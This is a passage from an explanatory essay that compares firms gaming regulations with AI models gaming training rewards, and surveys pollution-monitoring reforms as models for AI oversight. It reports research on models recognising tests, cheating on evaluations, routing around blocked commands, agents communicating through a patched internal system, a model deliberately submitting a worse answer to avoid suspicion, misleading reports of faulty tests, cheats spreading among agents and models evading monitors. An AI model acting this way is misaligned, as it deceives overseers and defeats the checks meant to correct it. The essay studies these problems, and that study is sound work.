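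Their best example begins with a 1974 ruling by the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that gave certain shares a "basis", or cost for tax purposes, of zero. A low basis normally hurts taxpayers because it increases their taxable gain when they sell. But the accounting firm PwC combined the ruling with another provision, which taxed some of the money that companies brought home from foreign subsidiaries according to the basis of what the money bought. With a basis of zero, the tax was supposedly zero too. The IRS revoked the ruling in 2006.

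A program can also look for loopholes without knowing any past examples. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025), the researchers translated a small set of corporate tax laws into code and had a program try thousands of ways to organise a multinational company. Structures that did the same business should have kept about the same profit after tax, but some kept much more. The most profitable group relied unusually often on two provisions of Dutch law, which pointed to the "Dutch sandwich", a well-known way to route income to tax havens. The method's weakness is that people have to translate each law into code.

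Language models can read a draft law directly, but early results were poor. In *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025), lawyers planted serious flaws in existing legislation, and models reviewed it as if working for the office that drafts Australia's laws. The best model found 10 per cent of the flaws. This 2025 result is a poor guide to what current models can do, and the scoring gave no credit for real flaws that the lawyers had not planted.

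Prediction markets provide a test against real outcomes. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?* reports that AI grades of market contracts' wording were far better than chance at predicting which contracts would lead to disputes. These contracts are much simpler than a tax code, but their flaws were not planted for the test.

The single batch may be the most useful result in SocioHack for a government department. It found more than half of the historical amendments without any training, so officials could start by asking an existing model for 60 plans. But a new law has no past amendments to compare the plans with, so lawyers would have to check each one. Even with training on the real rules, about 13 per cent of the distinct plans matched no known amendment. Some of those may be new loopholes, and others may be useless.

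Private advisers can run the same searches and keep the results secret. The LessWrong essay *Can we rely on law* argues that legal remedies may be too slow if AI speeds up the discovery of loopholes, though it is optimistic that the law can adapt. Blair-Stanek and colleagues proposed making taxpayers report any strategy found with AI tools that are not available to the public.

Searching existing laws for tax shelters is much harder than checking a new draft. If there are 100,000 existing legal texts and a shelter combines two texts, checking one new draft against them takes 100,000 comparisons, while checking all the existing texts against one another takes about 5 billion. Blair-Stanek and colleagues warned that tax advisers could afford that larger search more easily than the IRS.

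## How far firms and trained models are alike

The case for treating firms as a model of trained AI systems rests on a short argument:

1. Markets reward firms, and training rewards models, for success on a proxy.
2. The proxy leaves gaps between what it measures and what its author wanted.
3. Pressure to succeed on the proxy finds the gaps.
4. A patch closes the gap that somebody noticed and leaves others open.
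5. Patching alone therefore does not end gaming.

All of this assumes that people can tell gaming from ordinary compliance, which is not always easy.

### Compliance or gaming?

A driver doing exactly 110 kilometres an hour in a 110 zone is even closer to the threshold than Nvidia's H20 was, but nobody would call that gaming. When legislators set the limit, they knew that driving at 110 is more dangerous than driving at 90, and they accepted the extra danger in return for shorter journeys.

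This suggests that an act is gaming if it defeats the purpose of a rule in a way the rule's author did not accept when writing it. Volkswagen's software is an easy case, because it let cars pollute heavily on the road and the law specifically prohibited defeat devices.

The H20 is harder to classify. The chip was much worse than the H100 for training, as the government wanted, but still good at inference. The officials who wrote the rule seem to have overlooked its inference performance rather than accepted it, which makes the H20 at least partly a case of gaming. But they had published exact limits, so Nvidia could reasonably assume that they had accepted whatever a chip below those limits could do. Later policy cannot settle the question, because the government blocked the H20 and then agreed to license it three months later, though the chip had not changed.

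| Case | Defeats the purpose? | Did the author accept the cost? | A similar case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving at the speed limit | Slightly | Yes | Writing 500 words when the limit is 500 |
| H20 | Partly | Unclear | Making a program faster by cutting its accuracy to the lowest level the tests allow |
| Defeat device | Yes | No | Following the rules only during a test |

In the second AI case, the developer may have chosen the required accuracy carefully or left it at a default. The program would be good engineering if the developer chose the accuracy carefully and gaming if it was a default, and no one could tell which from the tests alone.

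### Recognising a test

A defeat device has to recognise a test and then change how the car behaves. Many AI models can do the first part. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

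Models' answers rarely mention this recognition unprompted. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal activity that distinguished tests from ordinary conversations in all six open models they studied. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers showed no sign that the model had recognised a test.

The evidence is mixed on whether a model's sense of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which altering that internal sense changed behaviour in some experiments but had little effect in others. The size and direction of the effect also differed between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

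Recognizing a test is therefore not a defeat device by itself, any more than a steering sensor is, but it still makes test results harder to trust. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model's outputs so often included statements that it was being tested.

### Testing the premises

The first premise fits models better than firms, because training directly optimizes a model's score, while a firm pursues profit. Firms and models also differ in what they do once the reward stops. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests, so any cheating there is probably a habit learned in training. A firm would usually stop using a loophole that was no longer profitable.

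The second premise is well supported. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training self-driving cars and could check nine of the reward functions in detail. Seven gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway to its destination than to one that stayed parked. None of the nine required a car to drive more safely than a drunk American teenager, by the researchers' rough estimate. Regulators have made comparable mistakes, as when Japan's fuel-economy rules rewarded heavier cars.

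People and models under pressure to meet a proxy often find its gaps, but not always. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model checked for cheating in cybersecurity tests attempted it at least sometimes. More capable models did not consistently attempt it more often. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), reward hacking persisted in models of up to 14 billion parameters despite changes to the prompts and the training method. But in *BAITBENCH* (2026), which planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, agents ignored the shortcut in 42.9 per cent of runs. People miss opportunities too, like the Pakistani taxpayers who lost money by staying just above a notch.

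Both fields offer clear examples of the fourth premise. Nvidia answered the second chip rule with the H20, which exploited a different gap. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how, after Alibaba's Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, its agents tried other commands to get around the block. At OpenAI, agents had been passing messages through an internal software system. The company patched the flaws they had used, but within days the agents found another way to communicate through the same system.

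The conclusion also assumes that the supply of gaps does not run out, which the five steps do not state. The repeated verifier repairs suggested that the supply can shrink when the tasks and the attacker stay the same. But if a developer closes ten gaps a week while new training tasks add ten more, the total never falls. It is therefore reasonable to expect that patching alone will not end gaming in a system that keeps growing.

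### Where the aims come from

A company wants profit before a regulator writes any rule, and a badly written rule does not make it want profit more. Training, by contrast, partly creates a model's aims, so a flawed reward might teach a model a particular exploit and also make it more inclined to please graders in general.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measured reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of the same version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

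| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader preferred. A separate model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

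The o3 result may overstate the problem in released models, which do receive safety training. Højmark and colleagues could not tell whether the model valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Still, the experiment is good evidence that an aim can grow during training. The nearest equivalent among firms is competition that drives honest manufacturers out of business, which changes the mix of firms in a market without changing any firm's aims.

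The difference also lets developers try to train a model to have different goals, whereas a regulator has to take a firm's profit motive as given.

### Do models know what people wanted?

Firms usually know what a rule is for. Raimondo told chip companies directly, and Volkswagen's engineers almost certainly knew that regulators wanted clean exhaust on the road as well as in the laboratory. It is less clear whether trained models represent the purpose of the specifications they game.

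In one task, o3 planned to copy the correct answer from the scoring system instead of writing a fast program. When METR asked ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently answered that its cheating was what the user wanted.

Reminding o3 of the intention did little to stop it. METR added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero reproduces the results:

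| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will support Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With only 20 runs each, the difference between 80 and 70 per cent is two runs, so the table cannot show which wording works best. It does show that o3 cheated in most runs whatever the wording. By contrast, METR knew of only one case in which a human tester had cheated in a similar way, although the testers earned more for higher scores. (A few humans used simpler tricks, such as starting the clock late.)

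AISI's results are less clear evidence that models know they are cheating. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the attempts as wrong less than half the time. They often said the action was permitted, which AISI thinks could be a genuine misunderstanding. Its cybersecurity tasks required hacking within set limits, which a model could more easily misunderstand than the limits in METR's programming task.

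A model can also recognise a shortcut and use it without questioning whether it is valid. In *BAITBENCH*, six of seven agents showed awareness of the shortcut in 88 to 100 per cent of the runs in which they used it. But DeepSeek V4 Pro questioned its validity in only 1.1 per cent of such runs, compared with 34.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### A criminological test

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) applies theories of human crime to specification gaming by AI. It draws partly on the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1938 that people who share a society's goals but lack legitimate means of reaching them may turn to illegitimate ones. Merton called this "innovation". A company that cannot meet an emissions limit at an acceptable cost is in a similar position, as is a model that cannot pass every test honestly.

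The researchers first asked seven models whether they would take shortcuts in hypothetical work dilemmas. The models chose the shortcut in 1 of 700 answers when responding as themselves, and in 64 of 700 when told to imagine having human impulses such as stress.

In the second study, models worked on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The researchers told the models to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. They varied the pressure on the model and whether they told it that a human auditor would review its changes. Each model made 120 attempts.

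| Model | Imagined dilemmas: chose the shortcut | Programming tasks: cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 120 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 200 | 103 of 120 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 200 | 83 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 2 of 200 | 120 of 120 |

Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which chose more shortcuts in the dilemmas, cheated in 69 and 65 per cent of attempts respectively. A model's choices in the dilemmas were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour, as a company's code of conduct may be. The researchers added Kimi and Gemini after the planned study.

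The model's reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification in 97 per cent of the cheating attempts, but only 30 per cent of the final reports explained it clearly. In one task, a faulty test expected 100 degrees Celsius to equal 210 degrees Fahrenheit instead of 212. GPT-5.6 wrote a special case for it and described the wrong number to the user as a "calibration expectation". By contrast, 70 of Kimi's 83 reports clearly explained the conflict.

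The theories about pressure and deterrence were less well supported. Pressure seemed to increase cheating and the auditor notice seemed to reduce it, but neither effect was significant after the planned correction for multiple tests. The notice's effect varied widely between models. Kimi cheated in 57 of 60 attempts without the notice and 26 of 60 with it, while DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often either way.

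### The designer's share of the blame

Knox and colleagues object that terms such as "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" "unfairly blame the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed utility function". If a reward function ranks crashing a car above leaving it parked, the person who wrote the function is at fault.

Ozer and Nti provide some of the best evidence for this view. Their original instructions gave two incompatible aims without ranking them, and many models chose the measurable one. The researchers then added a sentence saying that the specification took priority, that the model should leave a contradictory test failing, and that reporting the conflict was acceptable. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts.

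But the designer's error does not fully explain the cheating. The two Claude models followed the specification even without the extra sentence, so the instructions did not force models to cheat. METR's general requests not to cheat failed, perhaps because they did not mention the conflict or offer an acceptable way to stop.

The objection has less force for firms. A company's managers can understand a law's purpose, decide to defeat it and bear the penalty, so blaming them may deter others. With models, the practical reason to assign fault is to decide whether to fix the reward, the instructions or the training. The term "specification gaming" is still useful as long as it describes behaviour the designer did not intend, without implying guilt.

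### How cheating spreads

Most of these experiments tested models one at a time, but agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code to suit that test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

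Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause seems to have been a sentence telling them that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

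Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256 and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled submissions. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats grew from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When they warned others about the faulty test, it reached only 12 per cent.

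Avoidance schemes also spread among firms, as the diesel-engine software of the 1990s and banks' 364-day promises to lend suggest. In both settings, acceptance by whoever checks the work is a strong signal that a scheme will probably pass again.

Firms and AI agents probably copy for different reasons, though. A firm that refuses to use its rivals' loophole may lose customers to them, but Vaid's agents were not competing. A firm also has little to gain from a scheme that a court has struck down, whereas a third of the agents copied a cheat after a reviewer had rejected it. Some may have treated the cheat as permission, and others may have copied it because it was the only working method they could see. Firms try to keep profitable schemes secret, while the experiment made every agent's code visible.

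The habit of cheating did not always last. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent respectively. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

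The experiments are also limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The model also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in a study by Hu and colleagues, so the result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks.

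### Records, copies and lawyers

Developers can keep full logs and earlier copies of a model, and they can experiment on it. Højmark and colleagues made two copies of the same model and gave them opposite beliefs, which no regulator could do to a firm. In the English diesel case, by contrast, the claimants had to prove why engineers had chosen particular settings. Firms can also appeal, lobby for a weaker rule and hire experts who are better paid than the regulator's. A model in training can do none of this, although it may be able to tamper with its records.

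Developers may not read their records in time. According to Rogero, OpenAI's agents exploited the internal software system for over two months before a crash alerted the company. The records can also leave out crucial information. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

Outside evaluators' position is more like a regulator's. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In a 2025 trial, METR gave OpenAI a program to search o3's reasoning on 2,752 of METR's past requests, and OpenAI returned 25 examples. The comparison with firms therefore fits a government overseeing AI companies better than it fits the companies themselves.

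### Stopping at the threshold

Firms stop at a threshold because going further costs them money, but many AI rewards have no threshold to stop at. When a task rewards speed, a model can always score higher by appearing faster, and o3's copied answer seemed to take almost no time.

Gaming by firms and gaming by models are detected differently. Economists look for an unusually large number of firms just inside a limit, while METR looked for runs with impossibly high scores. METR's method fails when the score has a maximum, because a run that cheats can earn the same full marks as one that solves the task. For those tasks, METR used another model to search the transcripts.

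METR found cheating more than 43 times as often in a set of research tasks, many of which had no maximum score, as in a larger set where scores were capped at 1. The lack of a cap might be one reason. But the model could also see the whole scoring program in the research tasks, and those tasks may have been harder, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of a cap.

A model may also aim below the top score to avoid suspicion. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then submitted a deliberately worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks", and a search for impossibly high scores would have missed this case.

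## Changing the measurement and the payoff

Regulators and AI developers can have someone other than the agent take the measurements, make the measurements harder to predict, or make gaming less rewarding than honest work. None of these remedies requires changing what the agent wants, which is useful because a regulator cannot stop companies from wanting profit, and a developer who distrusts a model's aims may not know how to change them. Most of the evidence that these remedies work comes from pollution control, where researchers can compare the official readings with independent ones.

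### Who takes the readings

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the air and water, and reports to the state regulator. Because the factory chose and paid the auditor, auditors known for leniency got more business. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

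Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. They chose about half of the factories at random and made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings. Auditors knew the odds, but the visits were unannounced.
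- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more. The fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also took readings at factories that were still under the old system. The table shows how often each group reported a level of airborne particles between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
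|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, the auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. The bunching was therefore in the auditors' reports rather than in the factories' actual emissions. A regulator with only the auditors' figures might have concluded that factories were cutting their emissions just enough to comply.

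Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced these false readings by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions.

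Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes support one another. For example, a factory could undermine higher fees with a bribe if nobody checked the readings.

Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system still placed 39 per cent of readings just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 per cent there. Factories also knew each audit's date in advance and could run their filters specially for it.

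### Automatic monitors in China

China's central government had a similar problem with its own officials. It judged city leaders partly on air quality, but city environmental bureaus collected and submitted the data without outside checks. Starting in 2012, cities connected their monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to the central government in real time. The instruments for measuring PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, stayed the same.

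In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2019) compared readings just before and after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average level after the change. Satellite measurements of haze did not jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier. The published version (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) describes the increase as immediate and lasting.

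Falsification was common but not universal. Of the 74 cities with enough data to analyse separately, 33 had a statistically significant increase in reported PM10. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change. PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had little reason to falsify the other two.

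Earlier researchers had found suspicious patterns in Chinese air-quality data around an index value of 100, a threshold that mattered to officials. In data from after automation, Greenstone and colleagues found no bunching at the thresholds in the air-quality standards.

But cities still operated the stations, and some officials began to interfere with the air around the sensors. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials spraying water near monitors, and others in Xi'an stuffing cotton into the samplers. In 2016 the central government responded by handing the stations to six private companies, which it selected and paid.

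City governments then gave other contracts to the companies that ran their monitors. After the reform, the chance that a city had hired its assigned company in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a typical rate of 12.5 per cent for any of the six companies. After a city signed such a contract, its reported pollution fell while satellite readings stayed the same.

Fisman and colleagues estimate that collusion in these cities undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement, so possibly all of it. The calculation is rough, and cities chose whether to offer contracts, so the evidence is weaker than Gujarat's. Still, a fall that only the ground monitors recorded is hard to explain innocently. The increase in contracts also came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

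Each reform made one kind of manipulation harder, and some officials switched to another. AI developers have an advantage because their verifier can be a program that runs where the agent cannot reach it, so the agent cannot influence it by offering contracts.

### Published schedules and random checks

A regulator's control of the instrument helps little if the polluter knows when it is running. For decades the EPA let many US stations measure particles on only one day in six, on a calendar it published a year ahead. Technicians had to visit each site to collect a filter, and this schedule cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling.

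In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used 13 years of satellite data to compare the air on monitored days with the air on the other five days of the six-day monitoring cycle. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days, and more than 7 per cent lower when a county's recent readings were close to the legal standard. The difference disappeared when a monitor closed, and there was none at sites with daily monitoring.

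Local governments may have contributed, because they face penalties when an area fails the standard. They were 10 per cent more likely to issue warnings asking residents to reduce pollution on days when the monitors were running.

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) similarly found that fine-particle pollution was about 9 per cent higher on unmonitored days at sites that operated one day in three. The EPA stopped posting the monitoring calendar in December 2024, although it maintained that its own analyses did not support the findings.

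Removing the calendar may achieve little if the pattern stays regular, since anyone who learns one monitoring date can work out the others. It also cannot fix a second problem. The Inspector General found that pollution was about 4 per cent higher when daily monitors were off. The agencies that run the monitors schedule their maintenance and could choose days when they expect bad air, though the Inspector General found no proof that any agency had done so.

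Random inspection dates are much harder to exploit than scheduled ones, even with the same number of inspections. Suppose an inspector visits a factory on one day in six, and the factory switches off its filters on ten days. If the factory knows the schedule, it can avoid detection every time, but if each day has an independent one-in-six chance of a visit, its chance of avoiding detection on all ten days is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16 per cent.

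An experiment in the Indian state of Rajasthan tested unpredictable enforcement. Police stations set up checkpoints for drunk drivers either at one fixed location, the one judged best, or at three locations in rotation. The study covered 183 police stations, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) reports that rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. It also reports clear evidence that drivers learned where the police were and adjusted.

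Unpredictable tests therefore help most when people can easily change their behaviour for a short time. Zou found that counties with many manufacturers of wood products, which often run below full capacity, were more likely to have large differences between monitored and unmonitored days. A power station cannot move its production to another day so easily. A published test can work well if it covers all the behaviour that matters, as daily monitoring does, or if passing it requires a lasting change. On-road emissions tests combine public rules with unpredictable conditions.

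### The cost of secrecy

Secret tests can be unfair to firms that want to comply. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, runs an annual "stress test" that estimates how much money each large bank would lose in a severe recession. The estimate helps determine how much capital the bank must hold. Hintze (2026) reports that plaintiffs in a 2024 lawsuit complained that the Federal Reserve's opaque models produced volatile and sometimes unjust results. A bank has good reason to object if its capital requirement rises and it cannot find out why.

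In response, the Federal Reserve (2025) proposed inviting public comment on its models and disclosing more about them. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the plan in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). He argued that disclosure would make the test "weaker and less credible", partly because banks would game it. For instance, if a bank knew that the model underestimated losses on one kind of loan, it could make more of those loans and appear safer than it was.

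Consultation can also delay the use of new test results. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) kept banks' existing stress-test requirements until 2027 so that it could consider public comments first. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, dissented because he wanted to use new results that reflected the banks' current risks.

The Gujarat experiment suggests a compromise. The limits and the odds of a second check were public, but the dates of the checks were not. Factories could plan how much pollution control to buy, and auditors could judge how risky it was to lie, without either knowing which readings the engineers would repeat. This works less well for a stress test, because the details of the model affect what a bank must do to pass.

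### Hidden tests and new tasks for AI

Developers can keep tests secret with less concern about fairness than regulators can, because a model in training doesn't have to build factories or answer to shareholders. But a hidden test still has to match the instructions, or honest work will fail because it lacks a feature the task never mentioned.

Hidden tests are very good at exposing exploits, as they did with the lookup-table compiler. They become less reliable if the developer also uses them to set the reward, because every score reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a hidden test has ten true-or-false questions and reports only the total. Someone who submits one set of answers, then changes one answer at a time, can learn all ten in 11 attempts. A model in training may make thousands of attempts, and it can find the answers this way without planning the search.

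One solution is to keep some hidden tests out of training and use them only to check the result. Another is to generate new tasks for every attempt, as the Avalon-M1 developers recommended for their compiler environment, where an established compiler could supply the correct output for any new program. This approach is harder when no program can produce a reliable answer, as with a request to redesign a large piece of software. If the generator makes mistakes, the model may learn to reproduce them.

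A model can also recognise that it is being tested even when the tasks are new. A surprise inspection works because a driver or factory cannot tell when it will come, but a new task can still look nothing like ordinary use. For varied tests to work the way surprise inspections do with firms, developers also have to make them resemble real requests.

### When gaming pays

Even a reliable check has little effect if the penalty is too small. For a firm that cares only about money, gaming pays when

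gain > chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose a factory saves 100,000 rupees a year by leaving its filter off, and inspectors catch one offender in five. The penalty must then exceed 500,000 rupees to make gaming unprofitable. If inspectors caught half of all offenders, a penalty just over 200,000 would be enough. The 1998 diesel settlement, at $64 per engine, would have been a weak deterrent even if detection were certain.

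This calculation assumes that inspectors never punish an honest firm. If they sometimes do, honesty becomes less attractive, and gaming pays when

gain > (chance of catching a cheat − chance of accusing an honest firm) × penalty.

False accusations are unfair, and they weaken the deterrent. If the same inspectors also accuse one honest factory in ten, the penalty has to exceed 1 million rupees, because 100,000 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1) = 1,000,000.

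Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, give an example of the same calculation in AI training. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on difficult programming problems. The model could either solve a problem or overwrite the function that ran the tests. It earned a reward of 0.5 for code that ran and another 3 for passing the tests. A monitor examined each attempt and deducted 3 if it detected cheating.

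To find out what a monitor with no exploitable weakness would do, Wong and colleagues simulated some. They started with the correct verdict on each attempt and reversed it at random to reach a chosen level of accuracy. With 90 per cent accuracy, the monitor missed one cheat in ten and penalised one honest attempt in ten. The model was solving about 35 per cent of problems honestly when cheating began to spread, which gives these average rewards:

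| | Honest attempt | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Passing the tests | 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 | 3 |
| Expected penalty | 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |
| Average reward | 1.25 | 0.8 |

Without the monitor, an honest attempt would earn 1.55 and cheating 3.5, a gain of 1.95. The monitor reduces the expected reward for cheating, relative to honest work, by (0.9 − 0.1) × 3 = 2.4, so honest work earns more. By the same arithmetic, the monitor has to be right more than 82.5 per cent of the time for cheating to earn less than honest work. The reward here included the full penalty, whereas SocioHack's ranking of plans mostly hid how large a penalty was.

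The balance also depends on how hard the problems are. If the model solved only 20 per cent of them, an honest attempt would earn 0.8, no more than cheating. Wong and colleagues found that easier problems reduced cheating, even without a monitor. Cheating took over in every unmonitored run on the hard problems, but in only 60 per cent of runs on an easier set.

### Realistic monitors

The simulated monitors had an unfair advantage because they relied on the truth about every attempt, and a developer who knew that would not need a monitor. Wong and colleagues therefore also tested two realistic kinds, one that read the model's internal activity and one that used another language model as a judge.

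The simulated monitors with 70 and 90 per cent accuracy prevented cheating at least as well as realistic monitors that were equally or more accurate. Their errors were random, so training had no pattern to exploit, whereas a realistic monitor tends to make the same mistake in similar cases. Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it.

A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work. Four language models scored similarly as judges before training, but the more capable ones generally held up better during it. The trained model solved 19.4 per cent of problems honestly when GLM 5.1 was the judge, compared with 12.7 per cent with the original judge.

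Better-designed monitors also worked in other settings. In a medical chat, the model could earn a partial reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An improved judge reduced this behaviour by 23 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. In a biography-writing task, an improved judge reduced the invention of facts by 86 points.

These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model, in settings where the researchers already knew the exploit. Wong and colleagues warn that monitoring is no substitute for designing the environment carefully. The comparison with Gujarat is another reason for some caution, because the engineers there took fresh readings of the same pollutants, whereas a monitor usually judges an attempt from what the model has produced.

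### Charges and partial credit

Regulators can also change the payoff by replacing a cut-off with a gradual charge. If a factory pays for every unit of pollution, each unit it removes saves it money, so it has a reason to keep cutting even below the old limit.

The Gujarat study offers some indirect support for penalties that grow with the violation. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit, and those factories reduced their pollution the most once the readings became more accurate. But Duflo and colleagues did not vary the penalties, and the dirtiest factories may also have had the cheapest improvements to make.

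Charging for each unit of pollution can make false reporting more widespread than setting a limit does. Suppose the limit is 150 units and a factory emits 140. Under the limit, it gains nothing by reporting less. If it has to pay 100 rupees per unit, reporting 100 units instead of 140 saves it 4,000 rupees. Every factory now has a reason to understate its pollution, and the false reports no longer cluster just below 150, where an economist would look for them.

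A gradual charge doesn't correct a bad proxy either. A factory that pays according to the concentration of pollutants in its waste water can still dilute it with clean water. The EU's per-gram penalty for carmakers does not make the official emissions figures for plug-in hybrids more accurate. In Japan, a fuel-economy target that fell smoothly with a car's weight would have removed the bunching at each step, but every added kilogram would still have made the target easier to meet.

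The equivalent in AI is partial credit. A program that passes nine of ten tests earns nothing under pass-or-fail scoring but would earn 0.9 with partial credit. Partial credit distinguishes a nearly correct program from a useless one, which can help when honest success is rare.

Partial credit also weakens the reinforcement of a cheat, because the honest attempts in the same group score higher. Suppose one attempt cheats and scores 1, while three honest attempts each pass half the tests. Under pass-or-fail scoring the average is 0.25, so the cheat's advantage over the average is 0.75. With partial credit the average is 0.625 and the advantage falls to 0.375, so training still makes the cheat more likely, but more slowly.

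Wong and colleagues found much the same in practice. When they rewarded the model for the share of tests it passed, cheating took over slightly later, but the delay was not statistically significant. By the end of training, the model cheated almost the same amount under both kinds of scoring, because overwriting the tests still earned full marks.

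## Judging by purpose, and training agents to respect it

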